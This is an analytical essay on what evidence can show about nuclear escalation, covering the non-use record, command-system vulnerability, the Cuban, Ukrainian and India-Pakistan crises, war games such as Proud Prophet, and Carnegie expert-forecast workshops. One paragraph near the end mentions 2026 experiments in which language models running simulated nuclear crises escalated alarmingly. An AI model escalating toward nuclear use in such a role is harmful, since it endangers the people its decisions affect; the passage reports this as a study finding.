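Before the bombing of Hiroshima, the air force had orders, dated 25 July, to drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. The bombing of Nagasaki therefore wasn't an escalation in response to anything Japan did after Hiroshima. Bunk's *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation* recounts that the United States had only two bombs at the start of August, and that Japan surrendered before a third was available. The bombing stopped short of general nuclear war partly because the United States had too few bombs.

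The bombings of 1945, if they count as evidence, could support either the view that first use leads to escalation, since a second use followed within three days, or the view that escalation can be controlled, since the war then ended. Kahn thought that nuclear war was, for practical purposes, so far outside experience that historical analogies helped little, and that many of the field's ideas had to rest on abstract analysis.

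### What eighty years without use can show

The eighty years since 1945 do provide evidence about how often first use happens. If the chance of first use is *p* in each year, the probability of eighty years without one is (1 − *p*)^80. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 3.7 percent

A yearly chance above 3.7 percent would make such a long quiet period less than 5 percent likely, so statisticians call 3.7 percent the upper limit at 95 percent confidence. Lower rates are much harder to tell apart:

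| Yearly chance of first use | Probability of 80 years without it | Chance of it in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 1% |
| 1% | 45% | 10% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 31% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 65% |

The record practically rules out a yearly chance of 10 percent. It favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by only about 2 to 1, although those two rates imply very different futures.

The calculation assumes that the chance was the same every year, that the years were independent, and that the count starts after Nagasaki and includes every use since. The chance was surely higher in 1962 than in 1995, so 3.7 percent is an upper limit on roughly the average chance over the period. It applies to the future only if the future chance is similar to that average, and more countries have nuclear weapons now than in 1962. Kahn worried that a long tradition of non-use could become dangerous, because the West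 might let its nuclear forces develop weaknesses that would tempt an opponent to strike first.

Counting years can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If nearly all the danger comes from severe crises, the number of crises matters more than the number of years. Someone who counts ten such crises since 1945 can only rule out a chance of first use above 26 percent per crisis.

The eighty years without nuclear use provide no evidence about what would follow first use. Like the two engineers who agreed about the river but disagreed about the levee, an optimist and a pessimist about escalation may agree on the yearly chance of first use. They would then assign the same probability to eighty quiet years, so those years don't favour either view.

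Even a real case would provide little evidence about the chance of escalation. One first use without escalation would rule out, at the same 95 percent level, only a chance above 95 percent. It would take 14 such cases in a row to rule out a chance of 20 percent or more.

### Can the command links survive?

Ball's premise about command systems is the easiest to check without a nuclear war, because engineers can inspect an antenna or expose a radio to a simulated electromagnetic pulse. A partial test took place in July 1962, when the United States exploded a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific and some streetlights went out in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere and in space, so nobody has tested a modern command network against a full-scale pulse.

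Defenders of limited war can answer that Ball described the American command system of around 1980, and that governments can pay to protect equipment. Ball argued that some weaknesses are physical, since low-frequency radio needs large antennas, which are easy to damage, and that the Soviet Union could cancel out improvements at relatively little expense. Defenders can also answer that an enemy who wanted to keep a war limited would have good reason to leave the other side's leaders able to end it. Ball replied that Soviet doctrine had always emphasised attacks on command systems, and that even if the Soviets spared them, explosions elsewhere would black out some radio links and damage electronics.

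A limited war also needs working command systems on both sides. The Institute for Security and Technology (2024) thinks that parts of the American system need modernising, but that the growing vulnerability of other countries' systems is the greater danger. A country that fears losing control of its arsenal may try to protect it in ways that raise the risk of accidental or unauthorised use. If this is right, Ball's premise may now apply less to the United States and more to its opponents, and the weaker of the two systems limits how far a war can be controlled. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, wrote in Scientific American (1985) that scenarios of limited war assume leaders know what damage they have suffered and can still reach their forces.

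Ball's conclusion also assumes that losing contact would lead to more firing, not less, which engineers can't check. If the radio goes silent, a submarine crew with orders to hold fire unless told otherwise will do nothing, but a crew with orders to fire if its government has been destroyed might treat the silence as a reason to launch. British prime ministers write sealed letters to their submarine commanders for this situation, and the public doesn't know what they contain. The evidence that communication links would fail under heavy attack is fairly good, but whether their failure would lead to all-out war depends on secret orders and on how frightened people would respond to them.

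### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles on 28 October. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

The Cuban missile crisis bears on the premise that leaders close to nuclear war will look for a way to stop. On 27 October a Soviet missile crew shot down an American spy plane over Cuba, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to answer such an attack by bombing the missile site. Kennedy had that plan ready and a strong reason to use it, but he chose to wait. His decision is the best evidence in the record for people who think escalation can be controlled.

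Someone who shares Ball's worries can point to failures of control and communication that happened before any nuclear explosion had damaged the cables. Soviet officers in Cuba fired the missile without permission from Moscow. On the same day, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Messages between the two leaders took hours, which is why their governments set up the direct line the following year.

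Schelling's theory fits both sets of facts, because the accidents are the "something" left to chance, and fear of more accidents helped push both leaders into a deal. But a theory should get little credit for fitting events after they happen unless it predicted something its rivals did not.

The crisis's peaceful ending is weak evidence on its own. Suppose a person who trusts leaders to control a crisis would have given this one a 95 percent chance of ending without a nuclear detonation, and a person who doesn't would have given it 70 percent. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.4 in favour of the first person's view. It should be closer to 1 for claims about what follows first use, because leaders who fear a nuclear war may behave differently from leaders who are already in one.

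Kahn used to ask audiences what a president would do if the Soviet Union destroyed New York. By his account, large majorities around 1960 chose some kind of massive response, without contacting the Soviets. By 1965 the overwhelming majority wanted the president to use the hot line. Kahn attributed the change to serious and fictional discussions of nuclear war, and the Cuban crisis probably contributed. Informed people reversed their opinion within five years, although no such attack had occurred.

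### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never seen in its history. Stein treats the threats that followed as a weak version of Schelling's strategy. Russia kept its opponents uncertain about what would set off a nuclear response, while the United States tried to reduce that uncertainty through "learning by doing". It gave Ukraine a little more help, waited for Russia's reaction, and then gave a little more.

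Stein finds mixed support for Schelling's premise that leaders can gain something by raising a shared risk. The nuclear threats did not stop the United States from expanding its military aid, but they did limit what it sent and how fast. Both effects can be real, though people who think nuclear threats are mostly bluff cite the weapons that eventually arrived, while people who take the threats seriously cite the delay.

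Kahn's kind of control requires leaders to find an opponent's limits without crossing them, and the war also bears on whether they can. Stein judged in 2023 that the American approach had worked so far but had not faced its hardest test, a Russian defeat. She warned that success could make leaders overconfident about the next small step.

Later events partly provided that test. Russia had already given up the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after declaring it Russian territory. Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed bombers, including types that can carry nuclear weapons, at several Russian air bases. By Stein's account, Russian doctrine treats any attack on nuclear forces as a threat to the country's existence. Russia did not respond to any of these events with a nuclear weapon.

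Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons to the attack on its bombers, so anyone who expected a nuclear response to any attack on Russia's nuclear forces was wrong. But Russia's doctrine described when it might use nuclear weapons and did not commit Russia to using them. A forecaster who had put the chance of a nuclear response at 20 percent should lose only a little credibility.

It is also misleading to treat each step as another trial of the same experiment, because each new step tends to go further than the last. If Ukraine's supporters took 20 steps without a nuclear response, the usual calculation would put the chance of one at each step below 14 percent. But that calculation assumes that every step carries the same risk, so it may understate the risk of a next step that goes further than the first 20.

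### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft, and the two countries then attacked each other with drones and missiles. On 10 May India struck several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the organisation that looks after Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

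The fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 tested whether two nuclear-armed countries can climb several rungs with conventional weapons and then stop. It was a harder test than their 1999 war around Kargil, when India kept its aircraft on its own side of the line that divides Kashmir and accepted heavier casualties for doing so. In 2025 India struck deep inside Pakistan's largest province, and both sides still stopped within four days. Senior officers agreed the ceasefire over a telephone line that existed for such occasions, which supports Kahn's view that leaders can stop if they have the means to communicate.

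People who doubt that escalation can be controlled point to India's attack on the base in Rawalpindi. India may have chosen the base for its ordinary military value, but Pakistani commanders could have taken the attack as the start of an attempt to cut them off from their nuclear weapons. During the fighting, Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting was planned. The conflicting statements may have been a deliberate signal in Schelling's sense or plain confusion, and India would have found it hard to tell which. They are a small example of the pressure on command systems that concerned Ball, although the systems kept working.

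President Trump said the United States had brought about the ceasefire, while India said the two countries had settled it directly. If American pressure was decisive, the case is weaker evidence that opponents can stop without outside help. In a nuclear war involving the United States, no outsider would have comparable influence.

India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said afterwards that India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". If both governments concluded that they can fight more intensely than they used to think without setting off a nuclear war, the next crisis could start at a higher level of escalation. Stein's warning about learning too much from success applies here at least as well as in Ukraine.

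### The crises that stopped

Luck alone probably does not explain why leaders did not use nuclear weapons in Cuba, Ukraine and South Asia. Leaders who fear what would follow first use try hard to avoid it, and Costlow lists the danger of uncontrolled escalation among the reasons a country might refrain. Eighty years without use would therefore be expected if escalation were uncontrollable and leaders knew it, but also if it were controllable and leaders were cautious anyway. If anything, a strong and widespread belief in Ball's theory would make non-use more likely, so the absence of use cannot show that Ball was wrong.

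This also makes past crises a poor sample of the situations that matter. As a simplified example, suppose 90 percent of leaders in severe crises are cautious and use a nuclear weapon first in one crisis in a thousand, while the other 10 percent are gamblers who do so in one crisis in twenty. Suppose also that, after first use, a war would stay limited 80 percent of the time under a cautious leader and 30 percent under a gambler.

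In this example, nearly every crisis ends without nuclear use, and most of the leaders a historian could study are cautious. A historian who judged from all of these leaders would expect 75 percent of nuclear wars to stay limited. But gamblers would be responsible for about 85 percent of first uses, so only 38 percent of the wars would stay limited. Studying more crises that ended peacefully would not correct the mistake, because it would mostly add cautious leaders to the sample.

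The numbers are invented, and the bias could be smaller or even run in the opposite direction. A leader might use one weapon because the war seems unusually likely to stay limited. Still, testing these theories requires evidence about leaders who used a nuclear weapon first, and Kennedy's restraint in 1962 is evidence about a leader who avoided doing so.

Leaders' statements about escalation are not a reliable guide to what they would do. Costlow reports that senior Soviet officers regularly wrote that a nuclear war could not be limited, although there is considerable evidence that the Soviet Union planned for a limited one. A government that wants to deter an attack has good reason to say that any nuclear war would become total, whether or not it believes this. Kahn was shocked that some militarists, arms controllers and peace campaigners valued the idea of an uncontrollable war because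 they thought it made war unthinkable or strengthened deterrence.

Other weapons provide a few cases in which a similar line was crossed. In the early 1980s some Soviet strategists took comfort from Hitler's not having used chemical weapons in battle for fear of retaliation, but in that case the line held. The First World War is more informative because Germany did cross it, with a large chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915. Britain replied with gas five months later, and both sides used it until the war ended in 1918. The first use destroyed the barrier on the battlefield, as Kahn expected a few nuclear uses to do. Yet neither side attacked the other's cities with gas, so a limit on targets held for three years. Gas is a weak substitute for nuclear weapons because it could not destroy a government or its communications in an afternoon, and Ball's argument depended on that danger.

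## War games and expert probabilities for nuclear escalation

Gas warfare and crises that ended peacefully are poor guides to what would follow the first use of a nuclear weapon, so strategists have also produced their own evidence through war games and expert forecasts. In a war game, people play the leaders on each side and decide what to do as a crisis develops. In an expert forecast, people who study nuclear weapons, or who have a good record of predicting political events, estimate how likely each step towards all-out war is.

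### Proud Prophet, 1983

In June 1983 the US Defense Department began a secret game called Proud Prophet to test how its war plans would work in a crisis. Thomas Schelling had proposed the idea and directed the umpires. The department has released only a heavily redacted report. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article from the US Army War College, therefore reconstructs the game mainly from a magazine article and the accounts of two people who were there, Paul Bracken and Phillip Karber.

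Several hundred people took part, and play ran around the clock for 12 days spread over seven weeks. A red team of officials and intelligence analysts played the Soviet Union, following Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The blue team followed NATO's real doctrine and a modified version of the American plan for nuclear war. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions while stand-ins took their places.

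The game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to work out who was responsible. Soviet and allied forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered limited use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The red team replied in kind and the front stabilised. Both sides then moved on to larger weapons that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe, although American strategy assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after limited strikes. Next came strategic weapons against military bases. Finally, Weinberger ordered the massive strike that NATO doctrine prescribed as its last stage, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

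The war got out of control without the breakdown in communications that Desmond Ball expected. Both sides used a hotline to explain what they were doing, but neither believed the other. Neither side wanted a nuclear war, but they could not convince each other of this, so one of Costlow's conditions for a limited war was not met.

The game revealed that two groups of Americans, one of them playing the Soviets, had incompatible ideas of how the Soviet Union would answer a limited strike, though both drew on the same government's knowledge. At least one group was wrong, and the war plan depended on one of the two answers. Recognizing this problem did not require knowing what real Soviet leaders would do. War Room concludes that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, which is too strong because the "Soviets" were working from American estimates.

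According to Bracken, Weinberger and Vessey immediately discarded many strategies as either irresponsible or beyond what American forces could do. These included the early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack. A game is a good way to test whether forces can carry out a plan, because the answer depends much less on how frightened anyone is.

Proud Prophet is much weaker evidence about how often a limited nuclear war becomes an all-out one. Suppose an optimist puts that chance at 20 percent and a pessimist at 80 percent. If the game had faithfully copied a real war, its ending in all-out war would favour the pessimist by 4 to 1. But the designers chose an invasion that NATO was losing, and the blue team was following a doctrine that ended in a massive strike. If there was an even chance that these choices would have produced all-out war regardless of how real leaders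 would behave, the result had a 60 percent chance of occurring on the optimist's view and a 90 percent chance on the pessimist's, so the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5.

More games of this kind wouldn't help much. War Room mentions games in 2004 and 2018 with similar outcomes, but designers of nuclear war games want players to face nuclear decisions, so they choose scenarios that lead to them. The proportion of games that end in nuclear war therefore depends partly on what the designers wanted to study.

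### Twenty-six games and 115 teams

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American war games held between 1958 and 1972, many with senior officials as players. Players explained their decisions after each game, and Pauly looked for their reasons for not using nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation came up in 12 games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, and worry about reputation in eight. Ethical reasons came up in only three, and the wish not to set a precedent in one.

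Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, finds Pauly's study valuable but about a quarter of its classifications debatable. Pauly's article and its online appendix also describe most of the scenarios in only a few words. One game concerned a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that the players didn't use nuclear weapons. Another game, DETEX, is more informative because its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible. The players still didn't see how using them would deter further attacks.

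Pauly's games show why officials hesitate to use a nuclear weapon first, while Proud Prophet was about what happens once somebody has, so the two don't contradict each other. In a 1972 game, players reported that nobody would assure them that a conflict wouldn't escalate after nuclear use. They held back partly because they feared uncontrolled escalation, so their restraint, like that of leaders in real crises, can't show whether the fear was justified. War Room also criticizes a habit of ending exercises when play reaches the nuclear decision, which leaves few records of what players do afterwards.

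A more recent approach is to run the same game many times and change one thing. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, did this with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in two crises, one mild and one severe, with an equally strong nuclear-armed rival. The researchers assigned teams at random to four conditions:

- the team could break into the rival's nuclear command network, and its own network was also vulnerable
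- the team could break into the rival's network, and its own was secure
- the team's own network was vulnerable, and it had no way into the rival's
- neither network had a known weakness.

The third condition tests a claim close to one of Ball's premises, that leaders who fear losing their command links will be tempted to fire while they still can. Schneider and colleagues found no immediate incentive to fire early. Teams with vulnerable networks tended to let lower-ranking officers launch weapons or to rely on automatic systems, which makes an accidental launch more likely. Teams that could break into the rival's network played most aggressively, because overconfidence encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

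Random assignment makes these comparisons much more informative than a single game. If all the teams are a little too bold because the crisis isn't real, the differences between conditions may still be roughly right, since the boldness affects every condition. The experiment is less informative about absolute rates. With about 29 teams per condition, seeing no nuclear use in a condition would rule out only rates above 10 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

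The experiment also had to leave out the interaction between opponents that made Proud Prophet alarming. According to the Hoover Institution's archive record, *International Crisis Stability War Game*, the experiment was one-sided and had no umpires to rule on the results of each move, so no opponent misread the team's signals or hit back. Such an experiment can test how leaders respond to a weak command network, but not whether two frightened governments can stop a war together.

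Results can also depend on the method. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey with an online war game called SIGNAL to test whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, which are designed for more limited effects, make escalation more likely. They did in the survey, but the effect was smaller in the game. Nobody can say which method was more accurate without a real war to compare them with.

### Playing with nothing at stake

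Players in a war game know that nobody will die, so they may act more boldly than they would in a real crisis. If so, the escalation in Proud Prophet is weaker evidence than it seems, while the restraint in Pauly's games is stronger evidence, because officials would be even more cautious in a real crisis. But games could also make officials more cautious, since they may want to look responsible in front of colleagues.

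Ludvik repeats Pentagon official John McNaughton's remark, made during the Cuban missile crisis, that the crisis showed how realistic Schelling's games were. McNaughton had recently taken part in the games, so his comparison deserves some weight. But it concerns how officials argue in a crisis, and this one ended before anyone used a nuclear weapon.

The choice of players matters too. Pauly found that senior officials were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. The experiment by Schneider and colleagues included students as well as people from government, the military and industry. Even Weinberger was a substitute for the president, the only person who can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

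Bracken gives the best defence of war games in a book extract published by Macmillan, which is that they "show you things you hadn't thought about before". A single game can reveal an option that planners had missed, or a signal that two teams read in opposite ways. Players don't have to behave exactly as they would in a war for this to happen, and real fear would probably make confusion over signals worse. This is a good reason to hold war games, but not to use them to measure how often leaders would escalate.

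The same distinction applies to games played by AI. In 2026 several experiments that put language models in charge of simulated nuclear crises made alarming headlines. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, War on the Rocks, 2026) describes war games as a way to bring out human judgement where there is little real data. A language model can play thousands of games, which would give a precise estimate of how often that model escalates. It wouldn't give a precise estimate of how often presidents would escalate, just as more data from 1907 couldn't settle how well SRISK works on modern banks.

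### Probabilities without a record

Officials sometimes need a probability anyway. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies in the autumn of 2022 saw a 50 percent chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that this fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Russia withdrew the troops that November before Ukraine could encircle them, so nobody can say whether 50 percent was too high.

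The historical record doesn't provide a probability of nuclear war. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start and lists 60 incidents that might have led to one, but it does not calculate a probability because doing so would have required "considerable guesswork". A forecaster using these incidents has to judge how close each one came to war, and historians disagree about that. According to some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine off Cuba in 1962 ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo for launch and a fellow officer stopped him, but according to others the submarine never came close to firing.

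Good forecasters disagree as well. In March 2022, eight people with excellent records in predicting other events estimated their chance of dying in the next month from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 20 billion to 1 in 5,000.

### The Carnegie workshops

In 2024 Jamie Kwong, Anna Bartoux and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment set out to measure this disagreement and find its causes. They held three one-day workshops, on North Korea in Washington, on Russia in London and on China in Stanford, each with 12 to 14 participants. The 36 people who completed the exercise included nuclear policy experts, specialists on the three countries, expert forecasters and a few psychologists and scientists. One attended two workshops and another attended all three.

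Each workshop used four imaginary crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths. In one of the Korean crises, the United States announces that it will station nuclear weapons in South Korea. North Korea fires at allied aircraft and misses, an allied strike on the missile battery kills 12 North Korean soldiers, and a North Korean attack on an air base then kills 13 South Koreans and Americans. Participants had to say how far such a crisis would go on a scale with six thresholds, counting the initial crisis as zero:

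| Threshold | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The initial crisis, with 25 deaths |
| 1 | Another 100 deaths |
| 2 | The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert |
| 3 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region |
| 4 | The United States uses a nuclear weapon |
| 5 | The adversary uses a nuclear weapon against a US state |

The organisers treated the last threshold as all-out nuclear war. Every participant had to estimate five conditional probabilities, one for each step from a threshold to the next. They could also give probabilities for any of the ten possible jumps, such as from an alert straight to an attack on a US state. Participants discussed how each step might happen but kept their numbers private to avoid influencing one another. They could revise their estimates until they handed them in.

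### Multiplying the steps

If a crisis can only climb one step at a time, its chance of reaching the top is the product of the five step probabilities:

P(all-out war) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With a 10 percent chance at each of the five steps, the result is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. With 1 percent at each step it is 1 in 10 billion, and with 50 percent it is 1 in 32. If one person's estimate is three times another's at every step, their final estimate is 243 times as high.

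A crisis can also jump over any of the four thresholds between the first and the last, which gives 16 possible paths, and the total chance of all-out war is the sum of their probabilities. A jump can matter even if it seems very unlikely. If someone gives 10 percent to each ordinary step and 1 in 10,000 to a direct jump from the initial crisis to an attack on a US state, the jump is ten times as likely as reaching that attack one step at a time. The organisers made the jumps optional to keep the task manageable, and they acknowledge that this may have biased participants towards the step-by-step path.

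Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one takes account of everything that has already happened. Suppose a crisis must cross five thresholds to become all-out war. In one crisis in ten, the leaders are gamblers who have a 60 percent chance of crossing each threshold. In the other nine, they are cautious and have about a 4 percent chance. The average chance of crossing the first threshold is 10 percent. But most of the crises that cross it involve gamblers, so the chance of then crossing the second is 38 percent, and the chance for each later threshold is close to 60 percent. The chance of all-out war is therefore about 1 in 130. Using 10 percent for every threshold would give 1 in 100,000, which is almost 800 times too low.

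Participants could easily have made this mistake. Some didn't know what a conditional probability was when their workshop began, and some still struggled after the organisers had explained and practised it with them. Anyone who judged how likely the later steps seem today, rather than in a war that had already gone nuclear, will have given a total that is much too low.

### Twenty orders of magnitude

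The estimates were much further apart than the organisers had expected. For one of the China scenarios, the probabilities of all-out war implied by participants' numbers ranged from less than 1 in 800 billion billion to about 9 percent, a difference of 20 orders of magnitude. If the participants at these two extremes had each assumed that the crisis would escalate one step at a time, with the same probability at every step, the lower estimate would correspond to about 1 in 15,000 per step and the higher to about 62 percent.

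Part of this range means little in practice, because someone who says 1 in 10 billion and someone who says 1 in a million billion both think the event can be ignored. But the organisers note that the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 billion is real, because it could come from giving each step a probability of 10 percent or 1 percent, and good forecasters can usually tell those apart. The workshops' estimates varied too much to show whether crises with North Korea, Russia or China were the most dangerous.

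Disagreement on this scale sets a minimum for how wrong at least one of the experts is. If two estimates differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be off by a factor of ten or more. The participants' estimates spanned 20 orders of magnitude, so at least one was off by ten orders of magnitude or more. Researchers can calculate this minimum without a nuclear war, although they usually cannot check a forecast until its triggering event has occurred.

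Close agreement, however, wouldn't have shown that the participants knew the answer, since experts can share the same mistake. Before 2008, most official stress tests indicated that the banks were sound.

The method seems to explain some of the uncertainty, although the Carnegie Endowment attributes it to real disagreement about escalation and not to the method. Multiplying five rough guesses magnifies every error, and some participants were unsure what they were estimating. They also had no fixed period in mind. Nuclear experts mostly expected a war to unfold quickly, while forecasters expected it to be slower and said that a one-year limit would have lowered their estimates. But the eight people who forecast the danger to London also disagreed widely, even though they were skilled with probabilities and had a fixed period. Their highest estimate was about four million times their lowest.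 Better methods might remove several of the 20 orders of magnitude, but they would probably leave a very wide range.

The workshops found no relationship between participants' fields and how likely they thought escalation was. With only 36 people and such varied answers, the workshops could easily have missed a moderate difference between fields. Officials still can't use these results to decide which kind of expert to rely on.

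When estimates vary widely, the way the official combines them also matters. Suppose 12 of 13 experts put the chance of all-out war at 1 in 100,000 and the other puts it at 9 percent. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 0.7 percent, nearly 700 times as high. The organisers used medians because extreme answers would otherwise have dominated, and medians are a sensible way to describe a typical participant. But an official who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the mean, for the same reason that someone undecided between the two models of the Nankai Trough should average them. Severe disagreement can therefore make a risk more pressing, because a single pessimist with a fair chance of being right can raise the average.

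### Confident about different paths

In discussion, most participants stressed how hard it was to foresee the course of a crisis, but their estimates implied more confidence. On average, each participant's estimates implied a probability of 0.70 to 0.75 that an all-out war, if it occurred, would have followed one particular path out of the 16. If all the paths were equally likely, that figure would be about 0.06. Participants also disagreed about which path was most likely, with at least five different favourites in every scenario and eight in some.

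In one Korean scenario, a participant's estimates implied a 99.999 percent probability that an attack on a US state would come straight from the initial crisis. Another's implied a 100 percent probability that the crisis would pass through every threshold in turn, so at least one of them was badly wrong.

A similar argument shows that the group was overconfident. If 14 people choose eight different paths, at most seven of them, or half, can have chosen the one that a war would actually follow. Their numbers implied that about 70 percent of them would be right.

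The organisers say they don't know whether to trust the numbers or the doubts that people expressed aloud. A good reason to trust the doubts is that nobody asked the participants how confident they were in a path. The figure of 0.70 to 0.75 comes from multiplying their other answers, and multiplication exaggerates differences between paths. If a person's guesses make one path ten times as likely as its only serious rival, that path gets 91 percent of the total, even if the person would never have claimed to be that sure.

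### Optimism after first use

The same estimates imply what participants expected to happen after a first nuclear use. The organisers classed participants as optimists if their estimates made the war most likely to end with the adversary using nuclear weapons in the region, less likely to end with the United States using them, and least likely to end with an attack on a US state. About two thirds of the answers fitted this description, counting each participant's view of each scenario separately. In another 19 percent, the adversary was more willing than the United States to take nuclear risks, and in 10 percent the United States was more willing.

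This seems to favour Kahn over Ball, but the definition of an optimist is broad. Someone who gives the three endings probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent counts as an optimist, even though they believe one nuclear war in four would end with an attack on the United States.

The definition of nuclear use was also broad, covering any detonation outside the adversary's own territory, including a test in a remote place. Participants generally thought that a test or demonstration was the most likely way for a war to turn nuclear, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Much of their optimism may therefore be about explosions that kill nobody. They could still have been pessimistic about the situation in Proud Prophet, where both armies were firing nuclear shells at each other.

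Participants also disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter after the first use of nuclear weapons. If leaders keep weighing what they stand to gain, as in Schelling's theory, a war over Taiwan should develop differently from one that began with an accident, but the two should look alike if leaders care only about survival. Of the 39 sets of answers, 18 judged nuclear war equally controllable in all four scenarios, and the other 21 gave judgments that varied by scenario. The workshops can't settle which group is right, but they revealed a disagreement that a general argument about "escalation control" would have hidden.

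### Which steps to work on

The organisers think that one kind of result can survive all this disagreement. People who differ greatly about the chance of all-out war may still agree on where it would be most useful to reduce it. To find out, the organisers calculated how much the total would fall if the probability of a given step fell by 1 percent. The three highest-ranked steps were the same on average across the workshops:

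- from American nuclear use to an attack on a US state
- from the adversary's regional use to American use
- from a nuclear alert to regional use.

They found this consistency somewhat unexpected, but the arithmetic explains much of it. Cutting the probability of a step by 1 percent reduces the total probability of all-out war by 1 percent multiplied by the share of all-out wars that pass through that step. If 80 percent of them do, the total falls by 0.8 percent. The measure therefore doesn't depend on how likely the wars are, so participants can disagree about that and still get the same ranking. For example, a participant who gives every step a probability of 60 percent gets exactly the same ranking as one who gives every step 1 in 10,000.

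The consistency is somewhat informative, because a participant who expected sudden jumps would rank the steps differently, and a few did. But anyone who left out the jumps automatically gave every ordinary step the highest possible value. The organisers say the consistency comes partly from how they defined the measure.

Ranking steps by the benefit of each percentage point of reduction also leaves out how far a policy could reduce them. When the organisers told participants which step was most valuable to reduce by their own estimates, many struggled to think of any practical way to make it less likely. A policy's effect depends on both factors. If 30 percent of all-out wars pass through one step, a policy that makes that step 20 percent less likely lowers the total probability of all-out war by 6 percent. If 90 percent pass through another step, a policy that makes it 2 percent less likely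 lowers the total by only 1.8 percent.

The Carnegie Endowment therefore recommends more work lower on the escalation ladder, on keeping adversaries from putting their nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis. Participants' estimates implied that if an adversary put its forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. The recommendation is reasonable, but measuring its benefit in the same way as for the other steps probably overstates that benefit. This method assumes that avoiding an early alert doesn't make a crisis more likely to escalate in other ways. A government that holds off at first may order the alert a week later. And if the alert is a symptom of a leader's willingness to fight, preventing it might change little.

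In a separate forecast, *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025) used expert workshops to estimate a 1.3 percent chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and China by 2030. They identify a different factor as the most important driver of the risk, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in the region. They put the chance at 3.4 percent with such a deployment and 1.1 percent without one. Some Carnegie participants, by contrast, recommended regional deployments to show resolve and so reduce the danger.

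This conclusion also depends heavily on how the forecasters built their model. In their figures, a Chinese takeover of Taiwan by force raises the chance of an American nuclear deployment to 38 percent and the chance of a nuclear exchange to 2.0 percent. The second number follows from the first:

0.38 × 3.4% + 0.62 × 1.1% ≈ 2.0%

The same calculation gives their result for a failed Chinese attempt, to within rounding. The figures therefore fit a model in which a war over Taiwan makes a nuclear exchange more likely only by making a deployment more likely. In that model, if the United States sent no nuclear weapons, the chance of an exchange would be the same 1.1 percent whether or not China had just invaded. Few strategists would accept that, and any model with this structure will make deployment look decisive. Hu and colleagues may be right that deployments are dangerous, but their figures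 don't test the idea against other explanations. Reporting the probabilities to decimal places also implies more knowledge than anyone has. The Carnegie Endowment advises forecasters to give such probabilities to one significant figure, or only to the nearest power of ten, and to state the uncertainty prominently.

Early alerts are easier to study because they have happened before. *What Is Escalation?* (Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) records who did what to whom in 475 international crises over the past century, including when governments raised their alert levels, and measures whether each kind of action tended to shorten or prolong a crisis. The results support neither the theory that threats calm a crisis by deterring the other side nor the theory that threats inflame it. Data like these could improve estimates for the lowest steps, but not for the steps after first use, where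 the disagreement matters most.

Researchers can at least find out how much of the disagreement comes from the method. The organisers of the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear escalation workshops regret using a different country at each one, because nobody can tell whether the countries or the people made the results differ. *Nuclear Escalation Workshop* (2025) includes all the scenarios for others to reuse, so another team could give the same four crises to several groups.

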